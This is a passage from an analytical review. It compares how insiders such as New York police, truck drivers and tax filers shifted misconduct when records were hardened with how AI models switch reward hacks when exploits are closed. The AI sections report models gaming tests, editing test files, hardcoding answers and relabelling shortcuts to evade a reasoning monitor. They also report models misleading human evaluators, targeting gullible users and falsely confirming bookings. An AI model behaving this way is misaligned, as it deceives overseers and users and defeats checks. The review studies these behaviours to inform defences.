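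The department also hardened its records. *Managing Crime Counts* (Smith and Purtell, 2006) describes a system that audited every precinct twice a year. A separate unit reviewed every form that reclassified a crime, and auditors phoned one complainant in five to confirm the facts. From January 1999 the auditors checked 233,537 reports. They reclassified the crime as more serious in 4,608 and less serious in 972, and the error rate fell to 1.8%.

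Those corrections moved crimes to a more serious category almost five times as often as to a less serious one, which is what deliberate downgrading would produce. But the auditors also applied the law more literally than many officers and prosecutors did. They would count a scratch from a thrown telephone as a felony assault, so honest disagreement could produce the same imbalance.

Smith and Purtell concluded that the public could be reasonably assured that the figures were accurate. They relied on written procedures, patterns in the data and conversations with senior officers, and didn't observe or test the audits. One of their checks was the proportion of larcenies that officers recorded as grand larceny, which stayed around 35%. That proportion should have fallen if officers had increasingly downgraded grand larcenies to petty ones, but it would have stayed the same if they had turned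 away victims of both kinds at the same rate.

### What retired officers remembered

For *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting*, Eterno, Verma and Silverman (2014) emailed a questionnaire to 4,069 retired New York officers in March 2012 and received 1,962 responses. They excluded people who had retired before 1981 or gave no usable retirement year, which left 1,770. The officers rated each kind of management pressure from 1 to 10.

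| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to make crime figures look better | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Average pressure to reduce index crime | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Average pressure to downgrade index crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Average pressure to report crime accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

The jump from 34.5% to 55.5% probably overstates how much conduct changed. Officers who retired under CompStat were supposed to answer only about 1994 onwards, so someone who left in 1997 had about three years to draw on, while someone who left in 2010 had about sixteen. The oldest group could draw on whole careers, so comparing 30.3% with 55.5% is fairer, although those officers were recalling events from at least 18 years earlier. The survey asked whether an officer knew of any instance of manipulation, so it also can't show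 how common manipulation was.

If the audits had caused displacement, officers should have altered fewer reports and left more unwritten. The survey suggests that both practices became more common. On a scale from −1 to 1, the association with the later period was 0.350 for changing the wording of reports and 0.288 for not taking them. Tampering with filed reports apparently didn't fall, so it wasn't displaced. A simpler explanation is that growing demands for lower figures encouraged both practices.

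The statistical model supports that explanation. Each additional point of pressure to downgrade crimes was associated with 36% higher odds of knowing about altered reports, and each additional point of pressure to report accurately was associated with 12% lower odds. However, the same people gave both answers from memory, and an officer who resented management might have rated the pressure higher and recalled misconduct more readily.

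### Victims who were talked out of it

In an earlier survey by Eterno and Silverman, retired senior officers said that precinct commanders or their aides sometimes went to crime scenes to persuade victims not to file complaints, according to The New York Times' *Retired Officers Raise Questions on Crime Data*. Others, they said, urged victims to change their accounts so that the offence would count as a less serious one. The department's spokesman objected that a hundred respondents might be remembering the same notorious incident, a suggestion Eterno called "ludicrous". The survey didn't measure how often any of this happened.

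A squad commander quoted in NYPD Confidential's *One Police Plaza* said that victims had to tell their story to three or four officers and supervisors, whose questions steered it towards a less serious crime, and that many victims gave up.

The most detailed evidence comes from the 81st Precinct in Brooklyn, where officer Adrian Schoolcraft secretly recorded his supervisors. *Schoolcraft v. The City Of New York et al* (Silverman and Eterno, 2014) recounts that a supervisor at an October 2009 roll call told officers not to take a robbery report if the victim would not go back to see the detectives. Silverman and Eterno wrote as paid experts for Schoolcraft, but the department's own investigators substantiated 11 of the 13 cases he had brought to them.

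The Village Voice's *The NYPD Tapes Confirmed* describes the investigators' 95-page report. After a woman reported a robbery at knifepoint, a sergeant said she would be "locked up" if no surveillance camera showed it. She became frustrated, and nobody filed a report. Another woman, whose car had disappeared, went to the 81st Precinct. Officers there sent her to the 79th, which sent her to the place where the car had vanished to report it to the 81st. The sergeant's remark amounts to coercion. The second case is harder to classify because nobody threatened or deceived the woman, but being sent from place to place wore her down until she stopped trying.

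Schoolcraft, too, had reported problems. Three weeks after he spoke to the investigators, two senior officers had him taken from his apartment and held in a psychiatric ward for six days. The department denied that this was retaliation. It later suspended him without pay for more than two years, while officials publicly attacked his credibility.

Better records did not cause that treatment. If anything, the case shows what happens when the sensor can't detect a problem. The head of the captains' union, defending the precinct commander, said the precinct had rated very highly in earlier audits of its crime statistics. A union leader has reasons to say this, but it is entirely plausible. In the plant model, a person's silence is worth most when no instrument detects what she has noticed. At the 81st Precinct, Schoolcraft exposed missing complaints that the audits had not caught.

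### Can an audit find a report that nobody wrote?

An audit that samples only filed reports can't detect crimes that officers never recorded. Suppose a precinct has 100 robberies, of which officers record 10 as lesser crimes and leave 10 unrecorded. An auditor who checks the 90 filed reports finds 10 errors, or 11%. The commander then stops the downgrading and has officers turn away 20 victims instead. The 80 reports they file are all correct, so the error rate falls to zero, but the precinct is still hiding 20 robberies.

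Investigators found 46 crimes that were wrongly missing from the 81st Precinct's figures. Officers had misclassified 25, the reports for another 16 were missing, and the remaining 5 had never reached the computer system. An auditor who sampled the database could have found only the 25 misclassified crimes, or 54% of the total.

In 2011 the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, appointed three former federal prosecutors to review the audits. In its 2013 report, the Crime Reporting Review Committee called the auditing "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). But the committee found that the audits looked mostly for honest mistakes. Few controls prevented officers from refusing to write a report or supervisors from altering one before it entered the computer.

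The committee used the error rates in the department's audits to estimate how many crimes were missing from the official figures. Its estimates added 2,312 grand larcenies to the 2009 total, an increase of 4.6%, and 619 felony assaults to the roughly 16,000 already counted. These corrections hardly changed the trends. Between 2009 and 2010, grand larceny fell by 2.9% instead of 3.6%, and robbery rose by 5.4% instead of 4.8%. Because the estimates are based on errors in filed reports, they leave out victims whom officers turned away, and the number of those victims is unknown.

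The committee's interviews were also a weak test of whether officers were under pressure. Morganteen (2013) reports that every officer and commander interviewed denied it. The interviewees came from four precincts that, according to Eterno, the department had picked, and the committee had no power to compel evidence.

Other cities' audits can have the same gap. Chicago OIG's *OIG Crime Stats Audit* (2023) found that police had misclassified 3.1% of a sample of assault-related incidents. The auditors compared each written narrative with its code but did not check whether the narrative was accurate. If an officer had talked a victim into a milder account, the narrative and the code would have matched.

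Finding unwritten reports requires a record that the precinct doesn't control, such as New York's radio calls. Smith and Purtell describe how auditors followed a sample of calls from the dispatcher to the final paperwork and contacted the people involved. This can reveal a missing report if the victim phoned for help, but several of the 81st Precinct's victims walked into the station instead. Contacting victims can also fail if the persuasion has worked, because a man who has come to believe that he lost his wallet in a scuffle will tell the auditor the same thing.

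Hospitals keep another independent record. Eterno and colleagues point out that emergency room visits for assault in New York rose from 25,181 in 1999 to 47,779 in 2006, while police reported a substantial decline in assaults. Visits for firearm assaults rose from 224 to 514. I would not put much weight on those numbers

New York had more than 600 murders in 1999, so a series with only 224 firearm visits must leave out many shootings. Changes in how hospitals coded injuries could also explain part of the increase. Other independent evidence supports the police figures. Smith and Purtell cite a federal study in which the city's reported crime matched surveys of victims more closely after 1994, and its homicide figures agreed well with the medical examiner's. The large fall in crime was probably real, even if officers exaggerated it.

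### Electronic logs in trucks

American truck drivers who carry freight may generally drive at most 11 hours after 10 hours off duty. For decades they recorded their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, most drivers who must keep logs have needed an electronic device that connects to the engine and records driving time automatically. Strict enforcement began in April 2018.

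In a 2021 study, Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller compared small trucking carriers with large ones. Most large carriers already had electronic logging devices, so the mandate mainly affected small ones. Violations of the hours rules fell, especially among small carriers. Crashes did not measurably decline, and small carriers' drivers committed more unsafe driving violations, such as speeding. Many drivers are paid by the mile, and although the devices made it harder to add hours, drivers could still cover more miles in each hour.

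This is substitution, but it involves neither a new falsehood nor pressure on a reporter. It also suggests why a cleaner record can be misleading, since a regulator who looked only at hours violations would have seen a clear success.

In 2011 a federal appeals court threw out an earlier rule on electronic logs because the regulator had not dealt with the risk that companies would use the devices to harass drivers. For example, a dispatcher who can see that a resting driver has two legal hours left can call and tell her to use them, however tired she is. Congress then required protections, and the regulator's 2015 rules prohibit companies from using the devices to harass drivers. Drivers must be able to mute a device while they are in the sleeping berth, and any change a company proposes to a driver's log needs the driver's confirmation. A separate rule prohibits carriers, shippers, receivers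 and brokers from threatening to withhold work from drivers who refuse to break safety rules.

These rules show that lawmakers expected pressure on drivers, but they don't show that electronic logs increased it. Dispatchers could already demand impossible schedules when logs were on paper, and drivers could comply by falsifying their hours. An automatic record removes that option, so some demands may have become pointless. Dispatchers would still have reason to pressure drivers where the log depends on the driver's word, such as whether she spent a stop resting or loading. Counting complaints would be a poor way to tell whether pressure increased, because drivers depend on the same companies for their next load and may be reluctant to report them.

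### Four studies that measured substitution

The clearest figure comes from a 2017 study of Ecuadorian firms by Paul Carrillo, Dina Pomeranz and Monica Singhal. The firms had reported less revenue than their customers and other third parties had reported paying them. When the tax authority notified them of the discrepancy, those that amended their returns raised their reported revenue, often to exactly the figure the authority had given. They also raised their reported costs, which the authority found harder to check, by 96 cents for every additional dollar of revenue, a displacement ratio of 96%. A firm that reported another $100,000 in sales therefore added only $4,000 to its taxable profit.

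Dean Yang's 2008 study of Philippine customs found a similar result with goods. The government had hired private inspectors to check shipments from certain countries before they left port, but small shipments were exempt. In 1990 it lowered the inspection threshold from $5,000 to $500. Importers used small shipments less and sent more goods through export processing zones, which were exempt from duty. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same. Displacement was greater for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, as expected if switching methods has a fixed cost that only pays off when enough money is at stake.

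In a randomized experiment published in 2007, Benjamin Olken studied 608 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages learned that the government would certainly audit them, while the usual chance was about 4%. Engineers dug samples from the finished roads to estimate what the materials should have cost. The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending from roughly 28% to 20%, but it also led projects to hire more of their officials' relatives.

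That shift was towards people, but not towards the people who report problems. The relatives received jobs, and nobody silenced them. Nepotism was also an imperfect substitute for theft, because relatives on the payroll still had to work on the road, and the village got more of the materials it had paid for.

A 2019 study of Ghana's 2012 election by Joseph Asunka and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people turn from fraud to violence. The researchers randomly assigned observers to polling stations in 60 constituencies and varied the share of stations with observers to detect effects on the others. Observers reduced both fraud and violence at the stations they watched. Fraud moved to stations without observers in areas where one party dominated, and violence moved to them in competitive areas.

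Fraud and violence each moved to other places, but parties did not replace fraud with violence. At the observed polling stations, violence fell along with fraud, so the protection against one also reduced the other, an effect called diffusion of benefits. An observer can see both a stuffed ballot box and a beaten voter, whereas a seal on a leak sensor would not detect a threat to the engineer.

### Why insiders may switch more than burglars

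Research on street crime finds displacement in about a quarter of its checks, and it is usually partial. In Ecuador and the Philippines, displacement was much closer to one for one. Selection may explain some of this difference, since economists choose settings where they suspect substitution, and striking results are easier to publish. The results from Indonesia and Ghana show that displacement needn't be complete. But there are also reasons to expect more displacement inside institutions than on the street.

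A precinct commander who stops altering reports still has to beat last year's figures at the next meeting, whereas a burglar who meets a better lock can give up. The commander's motive persists because the organization keeps setting targets.

Insiders can also switch methods more easily than burglars can. An accountant who can no longer understate revenue can overstate costs on the same form. Insiders usually know what the auditors check as well. For example, a firm that receives a letter about its revenue learns which number the tax authority can verify.

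Finally, institutions often add everything up into one total. Inventing a dollar of costs lowers a firm's tax bill exactly as much as hiding a dollar of revenue. Different kinds of theft, such as stealing a bicycle instead of a car, are rarely such perfect substitutes.

The agent at the plant shares most of these features. But inventing a cost needs nobody's cooperation, while silencing the engineer depends on how she reacts. That may be why insiders usually chose another false record when one was available. The New York police pressured victims because a crime report begins with a victim's account, and without that account there is no report to falsify.

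## Do AI systems switch to another exploit when one is closed?

In experiments, AI models still being trained against a flawed measure often switched to another exploit when one was closed, but finished models, which no longer learn from their scores, mostly didn't. Insiders also switched. When better records stopped them from falsifying one figure, they mostly falsified another. Experiments with AI systems can test for switching under better control than studies of insiders can, because a researcher can copy a partly trained model, close an exploit for one copy, leave it open for another, and read everything both produce.

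Most of these experiments use programming tasks, and none includes a person whom the model could mislead or threaten. They test whether a model switches from one technical exploit to another, as expected from the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument when hardening is partial, but not whether it switches from tampering with records to targeting people.

### Two exploits closed, one left open

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on competition problems. The reward was the share of tests in an automated suite that each program passed. The suite had three known weaknesses. A program could fake the comparison between its answer and the expected one, end early in a way that looked like success, or change how the tests ran. A complete suite, which didn't affect the reward, showed whether the program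 worked. Beigi and colleagues counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed suite but less than 0.1 on the complete one.

Hacks made up 25% of the model's programs after 164 training steps and eventually levelled off near 65%. At about step 180, when the rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and kept training each copy against a different suite, without telling the model. For three of the copies, they closed two of the weaknesses and left one open.

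Sixty steps later, the exploit that still worked made up 85–91% of the hacks in each copy. Its rate was 49%, 54% or 61%, depending on which weakness was open.

Hacking was at 40% at the switch, but it was still climbing and would probably have reached about 65% anyway, so those figures don't show that closing two exploits made hacking worse. Any single copy is also weak evidence of displacement, because its one open exploit might always have been the favourite. The three copies together remove most of that doubt. With every weakness open, the rates of the three exploits could add up to only about 65%, assuming that each hack used one of them. In the three copies, they add up to 164%. On average, an exploit rose from about 22% to 55% when the other two closed, while the closed pair lost at most 43 points. That gives a displacement ratio of at least 76%, much closer to the ratio for the Ecuadorian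 firms than to that for most street crime.

Other measurements suggest how the model could switch so easily. At regular intervals, Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of example hacks and asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and by what mechanism. The model's score was the share of examples on which it answered all three questions well. The score passed 0.35 about 40 steps before hacking became common. After the switch, the copies got better at explaining the one remaining exploit 12 to 17 steps before they began to use it more.

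The model's reasoning about the example hacks also changed, from describing 82% of them as correct solutions at step 40 to describing 74% as wrong by step 200. Training had apparently taught it how the tests worked as well as a particular trick for passing them, and knowledge of how the tests work carries over to an exploit the model has seldom used. Model size also mattered. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored only 0.10 on the questions and hacked 8% of the time.

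### With every known exploit closed

The researchers trained another copy of the model with all three weaknesses closed, which is the closest match to a fully hardened record. The paper's text doesn't give this copy's hack rate, so it's unclear whether the model went back to solving problems or found a fourth exploit. The text gives only its score on the example hacks, which was 0.74 at the switch and 0.73 at the end, so the model could still explain exploits that were no longer rewarded.

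Correct grading had a clearer effect. When Beigi and colleagues rewarded one copy according to the complete suite, hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the copy's score on the example hacks hardly changed. After 80 steps, they brought the flawed suite back, and hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps from scratch. Only random rewards reduced the score much, and they are a poor way to train a model.

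At the plant, an agent may therefore look honest while the seal on the sensor holds, then return to tampering soon after the seal fails if the agent is still learning from its reward. A year of clean readings would be weak evidence that the agent had lost the ability to tamper.

A separate experiment in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what a model does when the obvious exploits are closed. It used 32 programming tasks on which the model could not edit the tests, read stored answers or fake a comparison. The only remaining weakness was that each task had just two or three test cases. During 60 steps of training, the model found formulas that fitted those cases and failed on others. On one task, both public examples had the answer 1, so the model returned 1 for a whole family of inputs.

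Such hacks made up 22.3% of attempts. An automated repair system cut this to 2.1% by adding test cases when the model's own solutions disagreed with each other. Lu and colleagues didn't train the model on unlocked versions of the same tasks, so the 22.3% doesn't measure displacement. It does show that a model can still exploit whatever a test doesn't check, even when the test is protected from interference. The equivalent at the plant would be a sealed leak sensor that measures gas in only one corner of the building.

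### A hundred rounds of patches

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) applies repeated patching to simulated regulations. Of its 72 settings, 32 reconstruct real rules as they stood before legislators, regulators or companies closed known loopholes, and the other 40 are invented. In each setting, a model reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a strategy. A second AI model works out which actions the strategy involves, simulates the consequences and assigns a score. Whenever a strategy exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, and later strategies that break the new rule earn nothing.

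In the standard ten-round run, the model found 61% of the historical loopholes during training without being asked to look for any. Liu and colleagues then extended five of the settings to 100 rounds.

| Setting | Loopholes found | Round with the best score | Pass rate in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government procurement | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
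| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

New loopholes kept turning up throughout the 100 rounds, and Liu and colleagues conclude that patching doesn't reach a stable state. The other two columns are more encouraging. Every best score came in the first half of the run, and in four settings no strategy passed in the last round, presumably because each one broke an accumulated rule or was malformed. The patches therefore seem to have made loopholes less rewarding, though they didn't stop the model from searching for them. The final pass rates are weak evidence, however, because the model normally wrote only six strategies per round. The 17% for airline tickets is probably one strategy out of six.

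The search continued partly because many patches addressed the wording of a strategy but not its mechanism. In the drug patent and credit card settings, later strategies used the same exploit, reworded to fit the new rules.

The reward design is probably another reason. It ranked each strategy against the others in its batch and added a bonus for beating the best score so far, so the best strategy in a poor batch still earned a good reward. The incentive to search therefore hardly weakened as the remaining loopholes became less valuable, whereas the agent in the plant model gives up on a route once it would lose more than it gained. The reward design may also explain why multiplying the penalties by 20 delayed the discovery of the first loophole without much reducing how many the model eventually found. The experiment was a simulation and is close to a worst case for patching.

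### Finished models and a harder target

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 already trained models on multi-step tasks such as searching logs and repairing damaged data. The models could look for shortcuts during a task but didn't learn from one task to the next. Thaman hardened the tasks by protecting the grading files, restricting what the models could read, checking each step and varying the intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate stayed at about 83%.

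In one run without the hardening, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain records from a large log, which takes about eight steps. It found a leftover grader file containing the answers and copied them in two steps. When Thaman removed access to the file, the model extracted the records from the log itself.

The most effective single measure cut exploits by 41.5%, and all the measures together cut them by 87.7%, which suggests that models did not freely replace one exploit with another. Fixed rules identified the exploits, however, and may have missed replacements of a new kind. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had passed and found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate of missed exploits of nearly 6%, about as large as the whole fall in the exploit rate. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and Thaman expects that more capable ones may find subtler exploits.

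Liu and colleagues compared fixed models and models in training more directly. They gave the same model the same growing list of patches but didn't let it learn from its scores. It found 43% of the historical loopholes, against 61% with training. Much of that gap came from the first loophole each version found, which covered 32% of the historical patches without training and 44% with it. Further search added 11 points without training and 17 with it. Fixed models can therefore look for substitutes too, but training makes a model better at it. When the fixed model wrote the same number of strategies without seeing any patches, it found 54%, so patching seems to have narrowed its search instead of pushing it towards new loopholes.

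### A written policy, and a shift in the mix

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight newer models on nine programming problems with faulty tests. Some tests rejected correct answers, and others contained wrong ones. Each condition had 360 runs, five for each model on each problem. Gomez counted a run as a hack if the model edited the test files or hardcoded an answer, writing in the expected output instead of computing it.

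The experiment had a baseline and four other conditions. One added a short instruction not to reward-hack. Another supplied a policy document that explicitly prohibited both kinds of hack. A third provided a channel for reporting problems to a human reviewer, and the last combined the policy with the channel.

| Condition | Hardcoded answers | Test-file edits | All hacks | Edits as share of hacks |
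|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 50 | 35 | 85 (23.6%) | 41% |
| Short instruction | 17 | 44 | 61 (16.9%) | 72% |
| Reporting channel | 32 | 22 | 54 (15.0%) | 41% |
| Policy | 12 | 23 | 35 (9.7%) | 66% |
| Policy and channel | 4 | 15 | 19 (5.3%) | 79% |

With the policy, the number of test-file edits fell from 35 to 23, but their share of all hacks rose from 41% to 66% because hardcoding fell further. The policy also wasn't hardening, strictly speaking, since it prohibited editing the test files but left them as easy to edit as before.

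With the short instruction, hardcoding fell by 33 cases and test-file edits rose by 9, an increase equal to 27% of that drop. This looks more like displacement, but the extra edits came almost entirely from one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its edits rose from 5 to 16 while its hardcoded answers stayed at 6, so it did not switch from one exploit to the other. Among the other seven models, hardcoding fell from 44 cases to 11 and edits fell from 30 to 28.

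The wording of the instruction may explain the exception. It defined reward hacking as getting a passing score without "a correct, general solution". Under this instruction, Gemini 3.5 Flash edited a test file in 16 runs. Each time, it changed a faulty test that its correct program had failed, so by that definition it hadn't hacked anything. Across the other four conditions, 70 of the 95 edits also accompanied a correct program. The edits were still a problem for anyone relying on the tests, because the models mentioned them in only 3 of those 95 submissions.

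Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception under the policy as well. Its edits rose from 5 to 9 and its hacks from 11 to 14. With the reporting channel alone, there were 13 hacks. With 45 runs per condition, changes of two or three cases could easily be chance, but the rise to 22 hacks under the short instruction is less likely to be.

The most harmful kind of edit, changing the tests so that a wrong program is recorded as passing, didn't become rarer. It happened in two baseline runs and in three runs with the policy and the channel, all from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These numbers are too small to show a trend, but the fall in total hacking came from other behaviour.

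### An honest way out

A correct program may fail a faulty test. The reporting channel let a model respond by sending a human reviewer a structured report that described the problem, listed what it had tried and recommended what to check. With both the channel and the policy in place, hacking fell from 23.6% of runs to 5.3%, and six of the eight models stopped hacking. The two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining hacks.

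The reporting channel didn't seem to make the models give up more often. They solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% without them. Of the 154 reports they filed, 153 named the actual fault in the tests, and only two came from runs that also contained a hack. Without an invitation to report, the models usually didn't mention such faults in their answers. They raised concerns about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44% of all runs, but in only 12% of the submitted answers.

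It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the channel itself. Four models stopped hacking with the policy alone. The channel's instructions also told the models that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, and that advice may have reduced hacking separately from the option to report. Gemini 3.5 Flash filed no reports when it had both measures, yet its hacks fell from 11 to 8, which could be due to chance or the wording of the instructions.

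Thaman's tasks also show that exploitation depends on how hard the honest alternative is. A harder version kept the same exploits but raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 steps to 23. None of the 13 models exploited less, and the exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The coding model that Beigi and colleagues trained could properly solve only about half of its problems, so an exploit was the only way to score highly on the rest, which may partly explain why it switched exploits so readily.

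In the plant model, displacement also depended on how much the agent lost by working honestly. If the agent can't meet its output target without neglecting a valve, the company could let it report the conflict and not lower its score for doing so. Otherwise, sealing a sensor removes one way of hiding the neglect but leaves the agent with a target it can't honestly reach.

### Closing exploits before the model learns them

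Continued training doesn't always lead a model to switch exploits. In their main experiment, Lu and colleagues showed a smaller coding model examples of both honest solutions and hacks, then trained it on 256 tasks with eight kinds of weakness. They compared repairs made at different times and tested each resulting model on 120 new, unrepaired tasks.

| Repairs | Tasks repaired | Hacks during training | Hacks on new, unrepaired tasks |
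|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 256 | 36.9% | 83.0% |
| Before training, one task at a time | 9 of 256 | 37.2% | 84.7% |
| Before training, copied to similar tasks | 192 of 256 | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| During training, copied to similar tasks | 256 of 256 | 0.06% | 0.0% |

Repairing nine tasks had no measurable effect, but repairing 192 almost eliminated hacking. The other 64 tasks still had two kinds of weakness that the model could have exploited, yet it hacked them only 14 times in the whole run. This is diffusion of benefits on a large scale, meaning that the repairs also reduced hacking on tasks that were not repaired. Beigi and colleagues found the opposite.

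Lu and colleagues suggest that training amplifies an exploit only if it succeeds often enough early on. With three quarters of the tasks repaired, the remaining exploits didn't reach that rate within 160 steps, though they might have in a longer run. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the model was already hacking 40% of the time when the researchers closed two weaknesses and left the third open on every problem. The studies differed both in when weaknesses were closed and in what share of tasks stayed exploitable, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

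A further test suggests that the timing of repairs matters. Lu and colleagues began repairing the tasks of a model that was already hacking. Hacking on the training tasks fell from 88.3% to zero within two steps, but the model's behavior hardly changed on new, unrepaired tasks, where it still hacked 85.7% of the time after 80 steps.

When an AI monitor read the model's reasoning and withheld the reward for suspicious answers, hacks made up 39.6% of attempts, slightly more than with no defence. The model learned to describe its shortcuts as ordinary engineering, such as "cache preheating", and the monitor soon caught fewer than 1% of them. A penalty based on what the program did when it ran, which the description couldn't change, reduced hacks to 0.14%, but it also withheld the reward from many valid solutions.

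Some developers already repair tasks during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents with collective rewards, describes 305 fixes across 114 collections of tasks during a single run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated agent that searched coding tasks for exploits, including many that hadn't appeared in training, until it could find no more. The number of fixes is weak evidence of displacement from one exploit to another, because some fixes were for broken tasks and others closed loopholes that had been there from the start.

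A company that runs an agent at a plant usually learns of tampering only after the agent has practised it. If the company then seals the sensor and retrains the agent while the log is still editable, it repeats the conditions under which Beigi and colleagues saw the most switching to other exploits. Sealing both the sensor and the log before retraining would be safer, as would testing the agent on a simulated plant where both are unsealed.

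## Do AI systems act against the people who judge or report on them?

AI systems can act against the people who judge or report on them. They have misled evaluators, steered simulated customers away from a failed booking, attacked a volunteer who rejected their code and, in simulations, blackmailed an executive. But these cases are weak evidence on whether hardening sensors and logs pushes agents to do this, because in nearly all of them nobody had blocked a way to tamper beforehand. Researchers did close exploits in the coding experiments, but those tasks involved no people.

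### Wrong answers that convince

Two experiments from 2024 showed that ordinary training can teach a model to influence the people who judge it, though both used small models that are now far behind the best. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and training rewards answers that the second model rates highly. An evaluator who marks an answer as wrong is reporting a problem on a small scale, because the mark can lead the developer to correct the model.

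In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after this kind of training. They gave 35 paid readers three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, and ten students ten minutes to judge a program. The table shows how often these people accepted wrong outputs.

| Task | What training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
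|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | Predicted verdicts of people judging similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a passage | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models barely became more accurate. The students spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. On the reading task, the trained models invented more plausible evidence, such as made-up statistics. They also argued more consistently, whereas the earlier versions sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

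The programming result is weaker evidence of influence, because the students could accept a faulty program without being persuaded. They mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own, and training had rewarded programs that passed simple tests.

These models could only write text, so they had no record to corrupt, and nobody had blocked any other option. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often with their wrong answers. This changed the goal of training, so it wasn't hardening, but it suggests that measuring results accurately can also protect the people who judge them.

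Detecting this kind of influence from a model's internal activity may be difficult. One method that reads this activity had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models, it did little better than guessing.

### Finding the users who will go along

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots directly on ratings from simulated users. In each round, a chatbot learned to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth. The main chatbot already had safety training, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted approval for drinking, gambling or theft.

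It could also learn to do this selectively. When only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot gave harmful advice to them and sensible advice to everyone else. Background notes made the 2% easy to pick out by describing them as gullible, but the chatbot could also use a cue unrelated to gullibility. When half the users were susceptible and only their favourite colour set them apart, it learned to target the users who liked red. When both groups opened with identical messages, it had to tell them apart during the conversation, and it gave harmful advice to 75% of the susceptible users and 20% of the others.

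Such targeting is hard for an overseer to notice. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot scored the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. If an agent at a plant with fifty engineers misled only the one who believed it, it could pass any inspection that relied on the other forty-nine.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't necessarily help either. When Williams and colleagues let it reason privately before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Even when conventional safety data made up three quarters of the training data, it did little to stop the behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Another language model played the users, so the percentages don't predict how often real people would go along.

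### A filter that stopped the lie

One of these experiments did block the chatbot's route to completing its task. A simulated user asked it to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a poor rating if the chatbot admitted it. Training on those ratings taught the chatbot to claim that the booking had gone through.

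Williams and colleagues then added a filter, a second AI model that removed harmful conversations before the chatbot could learn from them. The chatbot no longer learned to lie about bookings. It instead learned to talk users out of booking, which left them with no failed booking to complain about. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.

This is the closest case here to displacement from records to people, and it had a proper comparison because the same starting model was trained with and without the filter. A false confirmation is a corrupted output, while discouraging the trip influences the person who would have reported the failure. But the distinction is slight, since the false confirmation also influenced that person through the same chat window.

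The filter also wasn't hardening in the strict sense, because it screened the training data and left the chatbot able to lie. The tool's error message included an instruction not to suggest a booking after an error. The message was the same with and without the filter, so it can't explain the change, but it may have made this particular substitute easier for the chatbot to find.

Williams and colleagues consider the discouragement harder to detect than the lie, which users would probably discover eventually. But the discouragement may do less harm each time, because changing a plan is usually better than arriving at the airport without a ticket. In some of their other settings, filtering simply reduced harmful behaviour. The chatbot was still learning from its ratings, like the coding models that switched exploits most readily.

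### Newer models under new instructions

More recent work covers stronger models but mostly tests them after training. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios each, such as advising a shopper who can't decide between two watches. GPT-4o played the user, and another copy of it scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies.

Yue and colleagues then changed the instructions for two of the models. One version told the model to pursue an outcome, such as steering the user towards an option or making the user more dependent. The other told it to give complete information, respect the user's autonomy and avoid emotional influence. DeepSeek-V3.2's average scores changed as follows.

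| Strategy | Told to pursue an outcome | Told to respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging dependence | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| False claims of authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Pretended concessions | −0.23 | −0.39 |

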